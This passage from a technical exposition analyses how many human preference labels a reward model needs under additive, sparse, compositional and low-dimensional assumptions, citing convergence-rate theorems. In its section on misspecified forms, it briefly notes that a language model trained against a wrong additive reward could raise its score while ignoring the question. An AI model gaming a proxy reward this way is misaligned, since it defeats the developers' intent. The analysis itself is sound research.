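Stone (1994), in *The Use of Polynomial Splines and Their Tensor Products in Multivariate Function Estimation*, extended the result to interactions. The squared error falls like $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d^*)}$ for both ordinary regression and yes-or-no outcomes. With $\beta = 2$, the exponent is 4/5 for single coordinates, 2/3 for pairs and 4/7 for triples. In the earlier example, a pair of coordinates has 100 squares with about 10 labels in each, which is far fewer than 100 labels per interval but still workable. Huang (1998), in *Projection estimation in multiple regression with application to functional ANOVA models*, developed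 a similar theory for regression that also covers polynomials, trigonometric functions and wavelets, so the rate doesn't depend on using splines.

A stronger smoothness assumption further improves the convergence rate for interactions. In *Tensor product space ANOVA models*, Lin (2000) assumes that the interactions belong to spaces built from products of one-variable functions, which roughly means limiting their mixed derivatives as well. The best rate is then within a logarithmic factor of the one-variable rate for interactions of any order. As with the classes that Krieg and Ullrich studied, the constant may still be unmanageably large even though the exponent doesn't depend on $d$.

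### The number of terms still matters

Stone's theorems hold the number of coordinates fixed while $n$ grows, so the number of terms disappears into the constant. To see its effect, we can add up the errors of the individual terms. With $m$ terms, $\beta = 2$ and all constants set to one, the total squared error is $m\,n^{-4/(4+d^*)}$. A squared error of 0.01, the target used in the previous section, then takes

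$$n = (100\,m)^{(4+d^*)/4}$$

labels. The table compares these counts with those for a linear function and for an arbitrary smooth function. They are illustrations and not consequences of Stone's theorems.

| Assumed form | 10 coordinates | 4,096 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,000 | 410,000 |
| One term per coordinate | 5,600 | $10^7$ |
| One term per pair of coordinates | $3 \times 10^5$ | $2.4 \times 10^{13}$ |
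| Any smooth function | $10^7$ | $10^{2050}$ |

An additive model with 4,096 coordinates needs about $10^7$ labels, roughly as many as a model with ten coordinates and no additivity assumption. That is still around 60 times the size of Anthropic's dataset. Including all pairwise interactions requires many more labels, mainly because 4,096 coordinates form about 8.4 million pairs. Both models avoid exponential growth in $d$, but the one with all pairwise interactions would still need too many labels to be practical.

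Later theorems confirm that the error is proportional to the number of terms, even when that number grows with $n$. Sadhanala and Tibshirani (2017), in *Additive Models with Trend Filtering*, prove this for terms that may be smooth in some places and rough in others, or may jump. They also find that many standard methods, including smoothing splines, don't achieve the best possible rate for terms that can jump. These methods predict with a weighted average of the outcomes, using weights that don't depend on the outcomes. The squared error of the best such method falls like $n^{-1/2}$, while the best method of any kind achieves $n^{-2/3}$. If the constants in both rates are one, a squared error of 0.01 in a single term takes 10,000 labels at the slower rate and 1,000 at the faster one.

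*Minimax Additive Regression under Unknown Dependent Designs* (Ferrere, Gamboa and Loubes, 2026) allows the coordinates to depend on one another and obtains the rate $d\,n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$, with a matching lower bound. The rate requires $d \log n$ to be small compared with $n^{2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$. With $\beta = 2$, 4,096 coordinates and 170,000 labels, this condition fails because $d \log n$ is about 49,000 and $n^{2\beta/(2\beta+1)}$ is about 15,000. The two are equal at about 860,000 labels.

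They also require the joint density to stay between two positive constants that do not change with $d$, an assumption they call restrictive. It is hard to satisfy even when the coordinates are independent. If the density of each coordinate varied only between 0.9 and 1.1, the joint density of 4,096 coordinates would range from about $10^{-187}$ to $10^{169}$. Real embeddings are surely less uniform than that. The theorem supports multiplying by the number of terms, but it doesn't establish how many labels an actual reward model needs.

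Dalalyan, Ingster and Tsybakov (2012), in *Statistical inference in compound functional models*, prove a bound for interaction models that holds at every sample size and is again proportional to the number of terms. They work with an idealised version of regression and restrict how much the terms can overlap. Their examples allow each term to share coordinates with at most one other term. In a model with all pairs of 4,096 coordinates, each coordinate belongs to 4,095 pairs, so those examples don't cover the pairwise row of the table.

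The table may be too pessimistic because it allows each of the 4,096 terms to be as large as a function that stands alone, so their sum could vary by about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. With a reward gap of 64, people would essentially never choose the worse response. In Dalalyan and colleagues' formula, limiting the squared size of each term to $L$ multiplies that term's error by $L^{1/(2\beta+1)}$. If we set $L = 1/4096$, so that the whole reward varies by about 1, the number of labels the additive model needs falls from $10^7$ to about 1.3 million, or 316 per coordinate. A dataset of 170,000 labels would then give a squared error of about 0.05 instead of 0.27.

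Bounding the whole sum, as well as each term, can change the rate. *Minimax-optimal rates for sparse additive models over kernel classes via convex programming* (Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu, 2010) studies the case where $\beta = 2$ and the number of terms grows like $n^{4/5}$. The worst-case error never shrinks to zero if only the individual terms are bounded, but it falls at least as fast as $n^{-1/5}\sqrt{\log n}$ if the sum is bounded too.

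### When only a few terms matter

The count also drops sharply if most of the terms are zero. In a sparse additive model, only $s$ of the $d$ coordinates affect the outcome, and we don't know which ones. Raskutti and colleagues prove that the squared error can be as low as a constant times

$$\frac{s \log d}{n} + s\,n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+1)}.$$

The first part of the upper bound comes from finding the $s$ one-variable functions, and the second comes from learning them. The lower bound has $\log(d/s)$ in place of $\log d$ and holds when $s$ is at most $d/4$. The two bounds agree up to a constant when $s$ is much smaller than $d$.

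Finding the right coordinates takes few labels because, by Yang and Barron's rule, the number needed depends on the logarithm of the number of possible choices. There are more than $10^{29}$ ways to choose 10 coordinates from 4,096, but the natural logarithm of that number is only 68.

With $\beta = 2$, constants set to one and 10 relevant coordinates out of 4,096, reaching a squared error of 0.01 takes about 15,000 labels. It would take 5,600 if we knew which 10 mattered, while fitting all 4,096 terms would take $10^7$. With 100 relevant coordinates, it takes about 200,000 labels, slightly more than Anthropic's dataset contains. Most of the error comes from not knowing which coordinates matter until there are about 40,000 labels, and after that from not knowing the shapes of their terms.

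To find a sparse model, we can penalise the size of each term. Yin and colleagues describe a method called SpAM that does this. After each smoothing step in backfitting, SpAM multiplies the term by $1 - \lambda/\text{size}$, or by zero if that is negative, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a term of size 0.5 shrinks by a fifth, and a term of size 0.08 becomes zero. Raskutti and colleagues analyse a related method that penalises size and roughness separately, and show that it achieves the best possible rate.

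The same idea works for interactions. With 10 relevant pairs that share no coordinates, the formula of Dalalyan and colleagues gives about 32,000 labels, compared with $2.4 \times 10^{13}$ for all pairs. They also show that a method can reach this rate without knowing the smoothness, the number of terms or the interaction order. *Minimax-optimal nonparametric regression in high dimensions* (2014) also covers sums whose terms differ in smoothness.

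Whether this helps with a reward model depends on the embedding. Raskutti and colleagues assume independent coordinates, but the coordinates of a language model's embedding are usually correlated. A language model may also spread a property such as politeness over hundreds of coordinates, in which case a reward that depends on a few simple properties would not be sparse in the embedding.

### The price of a wrong form

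If the true function isn't additive, an additive model can't learn it. Huang shows that the estimate converges to the closest function of the assumed form. The distance between that function and the true one is error that remains however many labels we collect.

Suppose the reward of a response is its accuracy $a$ times its relevance $b$. This is a reasonable guess at how people judge answers, since a correct answer to a different question is worthless. Let $a$ and $b$ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. From the decomposition of a product given earlier, the best additive approximation is

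$$\frac{a+b}{2} - \frac14,$$

and the part it leaves out is $(a-\tfrac12)(b-\tfrac12)$. The average square of that part is $1/144$, or about 0.007, which is one seventh of the variance of the reward. An additive model therefore captures 86% of the variation. For the gap between two independently drawn responses, the floor is twice as high, at about 0.014, so no number of labels would bring the squared error of the gaps down to 0.01.

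The average hides some much larger errors:

| Response | Accuracy | Relevance | True reward | Additive approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and relevant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Accurate but irrelevant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mediocre on both | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Inaccurate and irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |

The additive model ranks the accurate but irrelevant response above the mediocre one, and choosing it gives 0.16 less true reward. This is a serious problem if the developer trains a language model to maximize the additive model's score, because the language model can raise its score by becoming more accurate while ignoring the question.

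These numbers come from minimising squared error. Stone showed in 1986 that a model fitted to yes-or-no labels instead converges to the additive function with the highest expected log-likelihood. *Generalized Additive Models* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986) describes the same criterion as minimising the Kullback-Leibler distance, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In this example the reward gaps never exceed 1, and in that range log-loss is close to a multiple of squared error, so the numbers would be nearly the same.

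The floor also depends on the data. If accuracy and relevance were always equal in the labelled responses, the reward would be $a^2$, which is additive, and the floor would be zero. But $b^2$ and the average of the two would fit the labels equally well. For a new response with perfect accuracy and no relevance, these three functions give rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5, so a model could have low error on the labelled data and still give such a response the wrong reward.

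An error floor isn't always a reason to reject the additive model. Suppose a developer measures ten properties of each response, and the reward is the product of two of them, but the developer doesn't know this. With $\beta = 2$ and constants of one, we can compare three models:

- The additive model has a squared error of $10\,n^{-4/5} + 1/144$.
- The model with all 45 pairs has a squared error of $45\,n^{-2/3}$.
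- The unrestricted model has a squared error of $n^{-2/7}$.

From about 100 labels to about 490,000, the additive model has the smallest error of the three, even though its form is wrong. Beyond that, the pairwise model is best. The unrestricted model doesn't overtake the additive one until about 36 million labels. Different constants would move the crossing points, but they show why a developer with limited data may do better with a model whose form is known to be wrong.

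### Choosing better coordinates

Additivity depends on the coordinates we use. The product of accuracy and relevance is not additive in $a$ and $b$, but

$$ab = \frac{(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2}{4},$$

so it is additive in their sum and their difference. A developer who used those two quantities as coordinates would have no error floor at all.

Yatracos proves that the one-variable rate still holds when the terms are functions of weighted sums of the coordinates, with weights learned from the data, if the number of terms is bounded. The rate also holds for products of one-variable functions, such as accuracy times relevance. Error here means average absolute error. The observations may depend on one another, provided the dependence fades quickly enough along the sequence. Several pairs from one ranking could satisfy that condition if different rankings are independent, but the dependence created by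 a labeller whose tastes influence the whole dataset would not. Yatracos's estimator selects from an enormous list of candidate functions, so it shows that the rate is achievable but isn't a practical way to train a reward model.

An additive score can rank responses perfectly even when the reward is the product of accuracy $a$ and relevance $b$. If both are positive, $\log a + \log b$ is additive and puts every response in the same order as $ab$, though its squared error can be large. Fitting an additive Bradley-Terry model wouldn't normally recover this score, because the fit has to match the sizes of the reward gaps as well as their signs.

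The usual score head is additive because it is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. The score can still depend on properties of the text in a non-additive way, because training changes the embedding too. For example, the network's earlier layers can compute the product of accuracy and relevance and pass it to the score head as a single coordinate. Analyzing rewards built from nested functions like this requires a theory that covers more than sums. Whether human preferences are close to additive in any natural set of properties is an empirical question.

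### Between additive and unrestricted

A developer who suspects that additivity is only roughly true can use a fit between the additive and the unrestricted one. Studer and colleagues split the fitted function into an additive part and a remainder, and add a penalty of $R$ times the squared size of the remainder. With $R = 0$ the fit is unrestricted, and as $R$ grows it approaches the additive one. Intermediate values of $R$ shrink the interaction without removing it. If the amount of smoothing is fixed, the additive part of the fit is the same for every $R$.

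One simulated example uses 200 observations of a function of two variables that is clearly not additive. With the best amount of smoothing for each method, the squared error is 17 for the additive estimate, 8.3 for the unrestricted one and 6.0 for the penalised one. The unrestricted estimate needs wide neighbourhoods to control the noise, which blurs the function. The penalty makes the estimate less variable where data are sparse, so the penalised method can use neighbourhoods about a third narrower. These settings were chosen by comparing the estimates with the true function, which is impossible with real data, but a standard criterion based on the data alone also gave good settings in this example.

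The method evaluates the function on a grid covering every combination of coordinate values. The example's grid had 50 by 50 points, and the same spacing in ten coordinates would require about $10^{17}$ points. For larger problems, Zhang and colleagues describe methods that fit the single-coordinate terms first and then add pairs one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduces the remaining error. The number of pairs to try grows from 45 with ten coordinates to 8.4 million with 4,096, at which point searching them is itself a computational problem.

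## What deep networks gain from compositional rewards and low-dimensional inputs

An additive model works only in coordinates that make the reward a sum, and a developer may not know any. Two later lines of theory don't need such coordinates. One assumes that the reward is built up in steps that each combine only a few quantities, and the other assumes that the embeddings vary in only a few directions. Under either assumption, deep neural networks can learn at a rate like Stone's, with a much smaller number in place of $d$.

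### Rewards built in steps

Kohler and Langer (2020), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, define a hierarchical composition model level by level. A function of level 0 is a single coordinate. A function of level 1 is a smooth function of a few coordinates, a function of level 2 is a smooth function of a few level-1 functions, and so on. Each smooth function in this construction is a component, with its own smoothness $\beta$ and its own number of inputs $K$. Apart from a power of $\log n$, the squared error of the best-fitting network of a suitable size falls like

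$$\max_{\text{components}} n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+K)}.$$

The hardest component, the one with the largest $K/\beta$, sets the rate, and $d$ doesn't appear in the exponent. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*, had already proved this rate for networks whose weights are mostly zero, and had shown that under mild conditions no method can achieve a faster rate over the whole class. Kohler and Langer showed that ordinary fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, achieve the same rate.

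Additive models are a special case. Each term is a component with one input, and the final sum is a component with all $d$ inputs. The sum is infinitely smooth, so we can count its smoothness as $2d$. Its exponent is then $4d/(4d+d) = 4/5$, the same as for a one-variable term with $\beta = 2$, so the sum avoids the curse of dimensionality despite having $d$ inputs. Interaction models work the same way, with $d^*$ inputs per term.

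The choice of coordinates matters less here because weighted sums of the coordinates are infinitely smooth too. If a language model spreads politeness over 300 coordinates, the weighted sum that recovers it adds one more component but leaves the exponent unchanged. The same is true of the sum and difference that made the product of accuracy and relevance additive, an identity that Nagler and Langer (2026) also use as an example in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*. A network can learn such coordinates from the labels, so the developer doesn't have to supply them.

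### A reward made of three judgements

Suppose a reader judges a response on accuracy $a$, relevance $b$, clarity $c$ and tone $t$. The reader combines the first two into a judgement of substance, the other two into a judgement of presentation, and those two judgements into a reward:

$$r = g_3\big(g_1(a,b),\; g_2(c,t)\big).$$

If each judgement has $\beta = 2$, the exponent is $4/(4+2) = 2/3$. The reward may involve all four properties jointly, for example if good presentation counts for little when the substance is poor. Its interaction order is then four, and Stone's interaction theorem gives an exponent of $4/8 = 1/2$, the same as for an arbitrary smooth function of four variables. With constants of one, a squared error of 0.01 takes 1,000 labels at the faster rate and 10,000 at the slower one. The labels don't record substance or presentation separately, but this doesn't affect the exponent.

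The difference grows with the number of properties. If 64 properties are combined in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, and so on, there are 63 judgements on six levels. The exponent is still 2/3, while an arbitrary function of 64 variables has an exponent of 1/17. If the errors of the 63 judgements add up, reaching a squared error of 0.01 takes about 500,000 labels, compared with $10^{34}$ for the arbitrary function.

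One difficult judgement is enough to remove most of this advantage. If $g_1$ had three inputs and $\beta = 1$, its exponent and that of the whole reward would both be 2/5. The three-judgement reward would then need 100,000 labels instead of 1,000, however easy the other two judgements were.

A rough late step can also make the earlier ones harder to learn. Schmidt-Hieber allows components with $\beta$ below 1, such as a square root, which is infinitely steep at zero and so magnifies small errors there. Each earlier component's effective smoothness is its own $\beta$ multiplied by that of the rough one. A two-input judgement with $\beta = 1$ has an exponent of 1/2 alone, but 1/3 if a square root follows it. Kohler and Langer exclude such cases by requiring every component to have a bounded slope.

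The properties that matter may also vary between prompts. Correctness may decide which of two solutions to an equation is better, while tone may decide between two letters of condolence. Kohler, Krzyżak and Langer (2020), in *Estimation of a function of low local dimensionality by deep neural networks*, study functions that depend on different inputs in different regions. One of their examples is bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., recorded with 12 attributes such as the hour and the weather. They conjecture that the weather is irrelevant during the rush hour on working days in spring and fall, but important on days off. They prove that the rate for these functions depends on how many inputs matter within one region, even if every input matters somewhere.

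### Why the method now matters

No method can beat Stone's rate if we assume only smoothness, but under a compositional assumption some methods do far better than others. Schmidt-Hieber compares networks with wavelet estimators, which sum short, wave-shaped functions fixed in advance, on rewards of the form $h(x_1 + \dots + x_d)$. With ten coordinates and $\beta = 2$, the exponent is 4/5 for the best-fitting network and at most 2/7 for the wavelet estimators. A wavelet estimator has to fit the function separately in each part of the cube, while a network can compute the sum first and then learn a function of one variable.

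The proofs construct a small network for each component and stack these networks in the order of the levels, so errors pass from one level to the next. In Nagler and Langer's bound, the error after each level is at most $C$ times the error before it, plus the new error at that level, where $C$ limits how much a component can magnify errors in its inputs. Suppose each of six levels adds an error of 0.01. The total is at most 0.06 if $C = 1$ but can reach 0.63 if $C = 2$. The exponent is the same in both cases, but the constant can grow exponentially with the number of levels.

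The powers of $\log n$ are also large enough to matter. Kohler and Langer's bound contains $(\log n)^6$, which is about 3 million for 170,000 labels. For the three-judgement reward, with all constants set to one, their bound on the squared error is about 1,000, too large to be useful. Nagler and Langer reduce the factor to $(\log n)^{2/3}$, which lowers the bound to about 0.0017.

### Composition alone is not enough

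Any function of $d$ coordinates is a composition with a single component, itself, which has $K = d$ and so gives Stone's original rate. Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that every continuous function of several variables can be built from sums and functions of one variable. If the one-variable functions were always as smooth as the original, networks could learn every smooth function at nearly the one-variable rate, which would contradict Stone's lower bound. So for some smooth functions, the one-variable functions must be less smooth than the original.

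To estimate how many labels a reward needs, it's useful to assume that its components are smooth and have few inputs, since we can't infer the number just from the fact that the reward can be written as a composition. This assumption is plausible for human preferences, because people seem to form intermediate judgements, but it's hard to check. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (Tang, 2025) similarly notes that compositional structure is often hard to justify in economics.

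These theorems describe the network that fits the labels best among all networks of a suitable size. Developers use gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the training loss, and it may stop at a different network. Schmidt-Hieber measures the difference between the loss that training reaches and the lowest loss that any network in the class could reach. If this difference is larger than the theoretical rate, the prediction error is of the same order as the difference. For example, if the best network would have a squared error of 0.01 but training ends 0.05 above the minimum loss, the error is on the order of 0.05, and more labels help only if they also bring training closer to the minimum. Schmidt-Hieber leaves open how fast the difference shrinks for gradient descent.

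A simple example shows why it might not shrink. Suppose each of 20 properties is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the reward is their product. This is a composition of 19 two-input products, so the theorem gives it a fast rate. But a network that uses 19 of the 20 properties predicts no better than one that uses none, because the missing property is equally likely to flip the sign or leave it unchanged. A method that looks for small improvements therefore has almost nothing to guide it. Human preferences are probably easier to learn than this, because a response that is better in one respect is usually somewhat better overall.

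The networks in the theorems are also tiny. For two-input components with $\beta = 2$ and 170,000 labels, Schmidt-Hieber's formula gives about 670 nonzero weights if its constants are set to one. A reward model based on a language model has billions, enough to fit every label including the noise, so reaching the lowest possible training loss would be a sign of overfitting. The theorems therefore show that the labels contain enough information to learn a compositional reward quickly, but not that standard training extracts that information.

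### Inputs that vary in few directions

Low intrinsic dimension is a property of the embeddings and can hold regardless of what people prefer. Suppose the embeddings have ten coordinates but all lie on a curve of length 1. Cells of width 0.1 divide the ten-dimensional unit cube into $10^{10}$ pieces, but the curve passes through a few dozen at most. With 1,000 labels, those cells contain more than 20 labels each on average. The other cells don't matter because no response falls in them.

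In general, data with intrinsic dimension $m$ occupy about $h^{-m}$ cells of width $h$, instead of $h^{-d}$. Repeating the earlier calculation with $m$ in place of $d$ gives a squared error of

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+m)}.$$

This is consistent with Stone's lower bound, because that bound assumes data throughout the region. Kohler and colleagues cite earlier proofs that kernel methods, which average over nearby points, can also adapt to low intrinsic dimension.

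Tang proves the rate for fully connected networks, up to a factor of $(\log n)^4$, when the data lie on a smooth surface of dimension $m$. An earlier theorem about these networks gave an exponent of only $\beta/(\beta+d)$ for general smooth functions, because its proof used a wider network than necessary. Tang's construction handles the coordinates in two halves, which reduces the width to about its square root and restores Stone's exponent. Tang also proves the compositional rate when the components are equally smooth. The results cover a broad class of losses, including the log-loss used for reward models if the scores are bounded. The other network theorems in this section use squared error.

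Real embeddings won't lie exactly on a smooth surface, but Nagler and Langer show that lying close to one is enough if the deviations are small compared with the cells. For $\beta = 2$ and a target error of 0.1, the cells are about 0.32 wide, and deviations of up to about 0.1 in each coordinate do no harm. A smaller target error needs smaller cells, and once the cells are small enough, the deviations count as extra dimensions. The relevant intrinsic dimension depends on how accurate the reward model has to be.

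The main result combines the two assumptions. Each component of the reward may have few inputs, or many inputs that vary together in only a few directions, and the component with the largest ratio of intrinsic dimension to smoothness determines how fast the error falls. Suppose a final judgement uses 20 features that vary in only three directions. With $\beta = 2$, the exponent in its rate is 4/7 instead of 1/6, and a squared error of 0.01 takes about 3,200 labels instead of $10^{12}$. Earlier work that combined the two assumptions measured the dimension only at the network's input, so its rates didn't account for this kind of dependence between intermediate features.

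### Measuring the dimension of embeddings

How much this helps depends on $m$. By the earlier count, 170,000 labels are enough for an error of 0.1 only if $m$ is about six or less. Even an intrinsic dimension of 20, far fewer than the 4,096 coordinates, would require $10^{12}$ labels if the reward had no further structure.

Most estimates of the dimension use distances between neighbouring embeddings. On an $m$-dimensional set, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows like $r^m$, so in high dimensions the second-nearest neighbour is hardly further away than the nearest. The TwoNN estimator, explained in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), takes the logarithm of the ratio of these two distances, averages it over all points, and inverts the result. If the average is 0.1, the second neighbour is typically about 10% further away and the estimated dimension is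 10; an average of 0.02 gives 50. The GRIDE estimator compares more distant neighbours, such as the 32nd and the 64th, to reduce the effect of noise.

These estimators allow for curved sets. *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models* (2024) contrasts them with linear dimension, the number of straight directions needed to explain most of the variance. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one but a linear dimension of two.

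Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, applied three such estimators to 28 open-weight models answering multiple-choice questions. They used the embedding of the last token, which is what a score head reads. The estimated dimension rose through the early layers, peaked, and then fell, and larger models tended to end at lower values. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* reports a similar rise in six models, with the peak in the middle layers. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3 with a method that corrects for small samples, using 483 sentences in each language. Taken at face value, these results are encouraging for reward models, because the score head sits after the last layer, where the estimated dimension has already fallen.

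*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that estimates of intrinsic dimension cannot be tracking its true value. Nearly all network layers have a limited slope, and a function with a limited slope cannot raise the dimension of a set. The true dimension therefore cannot increase across these layers, yet the estimates do. The estimates also fall far below the true dimension when it is high. With smoothness $\beta = 2$ and a target error of 0.1, underestimating the intrinsic dimension $m$ by ten makes the predicted number of labels too small by a factor of 100,000.

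Strictly speaking, the embeddings have dimension zero, because there are only countably many texts and each has a single embedding. This doesn't make rewards easy to learn. A dimension of zero describes the embeddings at distances so small that every text is alone in its cell, and no dataset has enough labels to treat each text separately. The number of labels needed depends on how many cells the embeddings occupy at the width that the target error requires. A layer can increase the number of occupied cells by stretching distances, even though it can't increase the strict dimension.

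The choice of texts also affects the estimated dimension. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compares 10,000 Wikipedia passages ending in nouns with 10,000 ending in prepositions, using the model Qwen3-8B. The nouns had the higher estimate in nearly every layer. With 25 words from each class and 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher estimate. The original sample had more than 2,600 nouns but only about 43 prepositions, so a typical preposition appeared more than 200 times and a typical noun about four times. The estimator used 128 neighbours, which were mostly the same word in other contexts for a preposition, but mostly other nouns for a noun.

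Preference datasets also contain clusters, because they include several responses to the same prompt. A dimension estimate from encyclopedia passages or multiple-choice questions may therefore not apply to them. An estimate from the preference data itself would depend on whether the neighbours were responses to the same prompt or to different ones. The published estimates are evidence that embeddings have far fewer effective directions than coordinates, but they are too unreliable to use in a formula where $m$ is an exponent.

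### What pretraining may change

The discussion so far has assumed that the network learns every component of the reward from the labels. In practice, a reward model starts from a language model pretrained on a huge amount of text. If the language model already computes the right features, the labels are needed only to learn the function that combines them.

Suppose judging accuracy requires combining 20 quantities in a complicated way, with $\beta = 2$. Learning to do this with a squared error of 0.01 would take $10^{12}$ labels. If pretraining has already produced features for substance and presentation, the remaining judgement has two inputs and takes 1,000 labels. The reward is as complicated as before, but the model has already learned the hardest component from the pretraining text. Nagler and Langer give an example with the same structure, a function of a few extracted features, and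 note that the features cannot have a higher intrinsic dimension than the original inputs. Their theorem assumes that the network learns everything from the labelled data, so the claim about pretraining is an extrapolation from it.

The saving could be larger still if the reward is a linear function of the features. If the features vary in only 50 linear directions, reaching a squared error of 0.01 takes about 5,000 labels, instead of the 410,000 counted earlier for all 4,096 coordinates. Schulte and Rügamer found that the usual estimates of intrinsic dimension closely follow how evenly the variance is spread over linear directions. If so, the estimates may be more informative about how hard it is to fit a score head than about the curved surfaces they were designed to measure. But variance can be misleading, because a direction in which embeddings hardly vary may be the one that separates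 a correct answer from a wrong one.

All of this depends on the quality of the features. Pretraining rewards a language model for predicting text, and a distinction that matters to people may help little with that. If a correct proof and a subtly flawed one have the same embedding, no function of the embedding can score them differently, which creates an error floor. Slightly wrong features have a similar effect. If a feature is off by 0.1 and the reward changes one for one with it, the reward is off by 0.1 however many labels the developer collects for the score head. Training the whole network can repair the feature, but then the labels are again needed to learn the difficult component.

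## Convergence rates proved for pairwise preference labels

Most of these theorems assume direct measurements of the function being learned, but a preference label only compares two of its values. Since 2023, several groups have proved convergence rates for such comparisons. The best of these rates has the same exponent as Stone's rate for a function of a single response. Some published bounds give much slower rates, mostly because of how they were proved rather than because comparisons are less informative.

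### Bradley-Terry as an interaction model

Let $g(u,v)$ be the log-odds that a response with embedding $u$ beats one with embedding $v$. If all we assume is that $g$ is smooth, it is an arbitrary function of $2d$ coordinates, and Stone's exponent for the squared error is $2\beta/(2\beta+2d)$. The Bradley-Terry model requires

$$g(u,v) = r(u) - r(v),$$

which is a sum of two terms that each depend on $d$ coordinates. The interaction order falls from $2d$ to $d$, and the exponent improves to $2\beta/(2\beta+d)$. With $d = 10$ and $\beta = 2$, it rises from 1/6 to 2/7. With constants of one, the number of labels needed for a squared error of 0.01 falls from $10^{12}$ to $10^7$. Stone didn't write about reward models, so this is an inference from the 1994 theorem on interactions.

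If we cut each of the ten coordinates in half, a response falls into one of 1,024 cells, and a pair of responses into one of about a million pairs of cells. With 170,000 labels, each pair of cells has 0.16 labels on average, so we can't learn an arbitrary preference function even at this coarse resolution. The Bradley-Terry model needs fewer labels because each cell appears in about 330 of the 170,000 labels, and all of these are evidence about the reward in that cell.

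Swapping the two responses should only flip the sign of $g$ under any model, so this part of the restriction is trivial, and it helps at most as much as doubling the data. The Bradley-Terry model restricts $g$ much more, because it also determines the probabilities for comparisons that nobody has made. If A beats B with probability 0.73 and B beats C with probability 0.73, both reward gaps are 1, so A must beat C with probability 0.88. Under an arbitrary preference function, C could be preferred to A.

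The inference is weak because Stone's density condition requires every combination of $u$ and $v$ to occur, but the two responses in a pair usually answer the same prompt. Suppose six of the ten coordinates describe the prompt and four describe the response. An arbitrary preference function then has 14 inputs instead of 20, and the Bradley-Terry model reduces them to 10. The gain is smaller, with the number of labels needed falling from $10^9$ to $10^7$. If the responses come from a short fixed list and only the prompt varies, the model doesn't improve the exponent at all, because each response's reward and each pair's log-odds are then functions of the prompt alone.

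Stone's lower bound also applies to pairwise comparisons. A bump of width $h$ in the reward affects only comparisons that involve a response inside the bump. About $2nh^d$ comparisons do, and each provides evidence of the bump proportional to its squared height, so the total evidence is of the same order as in Stone's argument. Therefore no method can achieve a better exponent than $2\beta/(2\beta+d)$ for an arbitrary smooth Bradley-Terry reward, and we can compare the published theorems with this limit.

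### What one label carries

If the first response wins with probability $p$, one label has Fisher information $p(1-p)$ about the log-odds. Fisher information measures how well an observation distinguishes nearby values of an unknown quantity. With $k$ independent labels, a good estimate has variance of about $1/(k\,p(1-p))$. The table shows how many labels on the same pair are needed to estimate the reward gap with a standard error of 0.1.

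| Reward gap | Probability $p$ | Information per label | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 400 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 509 |
| 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 2,105 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | 15,000 |

When one response is much better than the other, labels carry little information about the size of the reward gap because the worse response rarely wins. With a gap of 5, it wins about once in 150 comparisons, and with a gap of 5.5, about once in 250. Telling these two gaps apart takes thousands of labels.

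With the same number of labels, a lopsided pair gives a less accurate estimate of the gap than an even pair does, but a more accurate estimate of the winning probability. With 100 labels, the standard error of the estimated probability is 0.05 when $p = 0.5$ and 0.02 when $p = 0.95$.

This also lets us correct the earlier label counts, which set the noise variance to one. A direct measurement with noise variance $v$ has information $1/v$, so even the most informative preference label is only as good as a measurement of the gap with noise variance 4. When we average over neighbours, multiplying the noise variance by 4 has the same effect as dividing $n$ by 4, so the counts should be at least four times as high for reward gaps. An additive reward in ten coordinates would take about 22,000 labels instead of 5,600, and an arbitrary smooth one about 40 million instead of 10 million. The exponents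 stay the same as long as the gaps are bounded.

### Linear rewards

The simplest case is a reward that is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study this case, taking the features from a pretrained language model without its last layer. They hold the features fixed and fit the weights by maximum likelihood, which is the usual Bradley-Terry training. Let $\theta^*$ be the true weights, $\hat\theta$ the fitted ones, and $z_i$ the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in pair $i$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

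$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\cdot z_i\right]^2 \le C^2\,\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The left side is the squared error of the reward gaps, averaged over the labelled pairs. It falls like $1/n$, the usual rate for a model with a fixed number of parameters. With ten features and $C = 1$, reaching an error of 0.01 takes about 1,300 labels for 95% confidence and 1,700 for 99.9%. With 4,096 features, it takes about 410,000 labels at either confidence level, as calculated earlier, so raising the confidence adds very few labels compared with adding features.

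The constant $C$ depends on how large the reward gap between two compared items can be. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a constant $\kappa$ as one divided by the smallest slope of the curve that converts reward gaps into preference probabilities. For the Bradley-Terry model the slope is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the preference probability, so $\kappa$ is about 22 if gaps can reach 3 and 150 if they can reach 5. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) gives a version of the linear bound that includes the square of a constant that plays the same role, which multiplies the number of labels by about 490 if gaps can reach 3.

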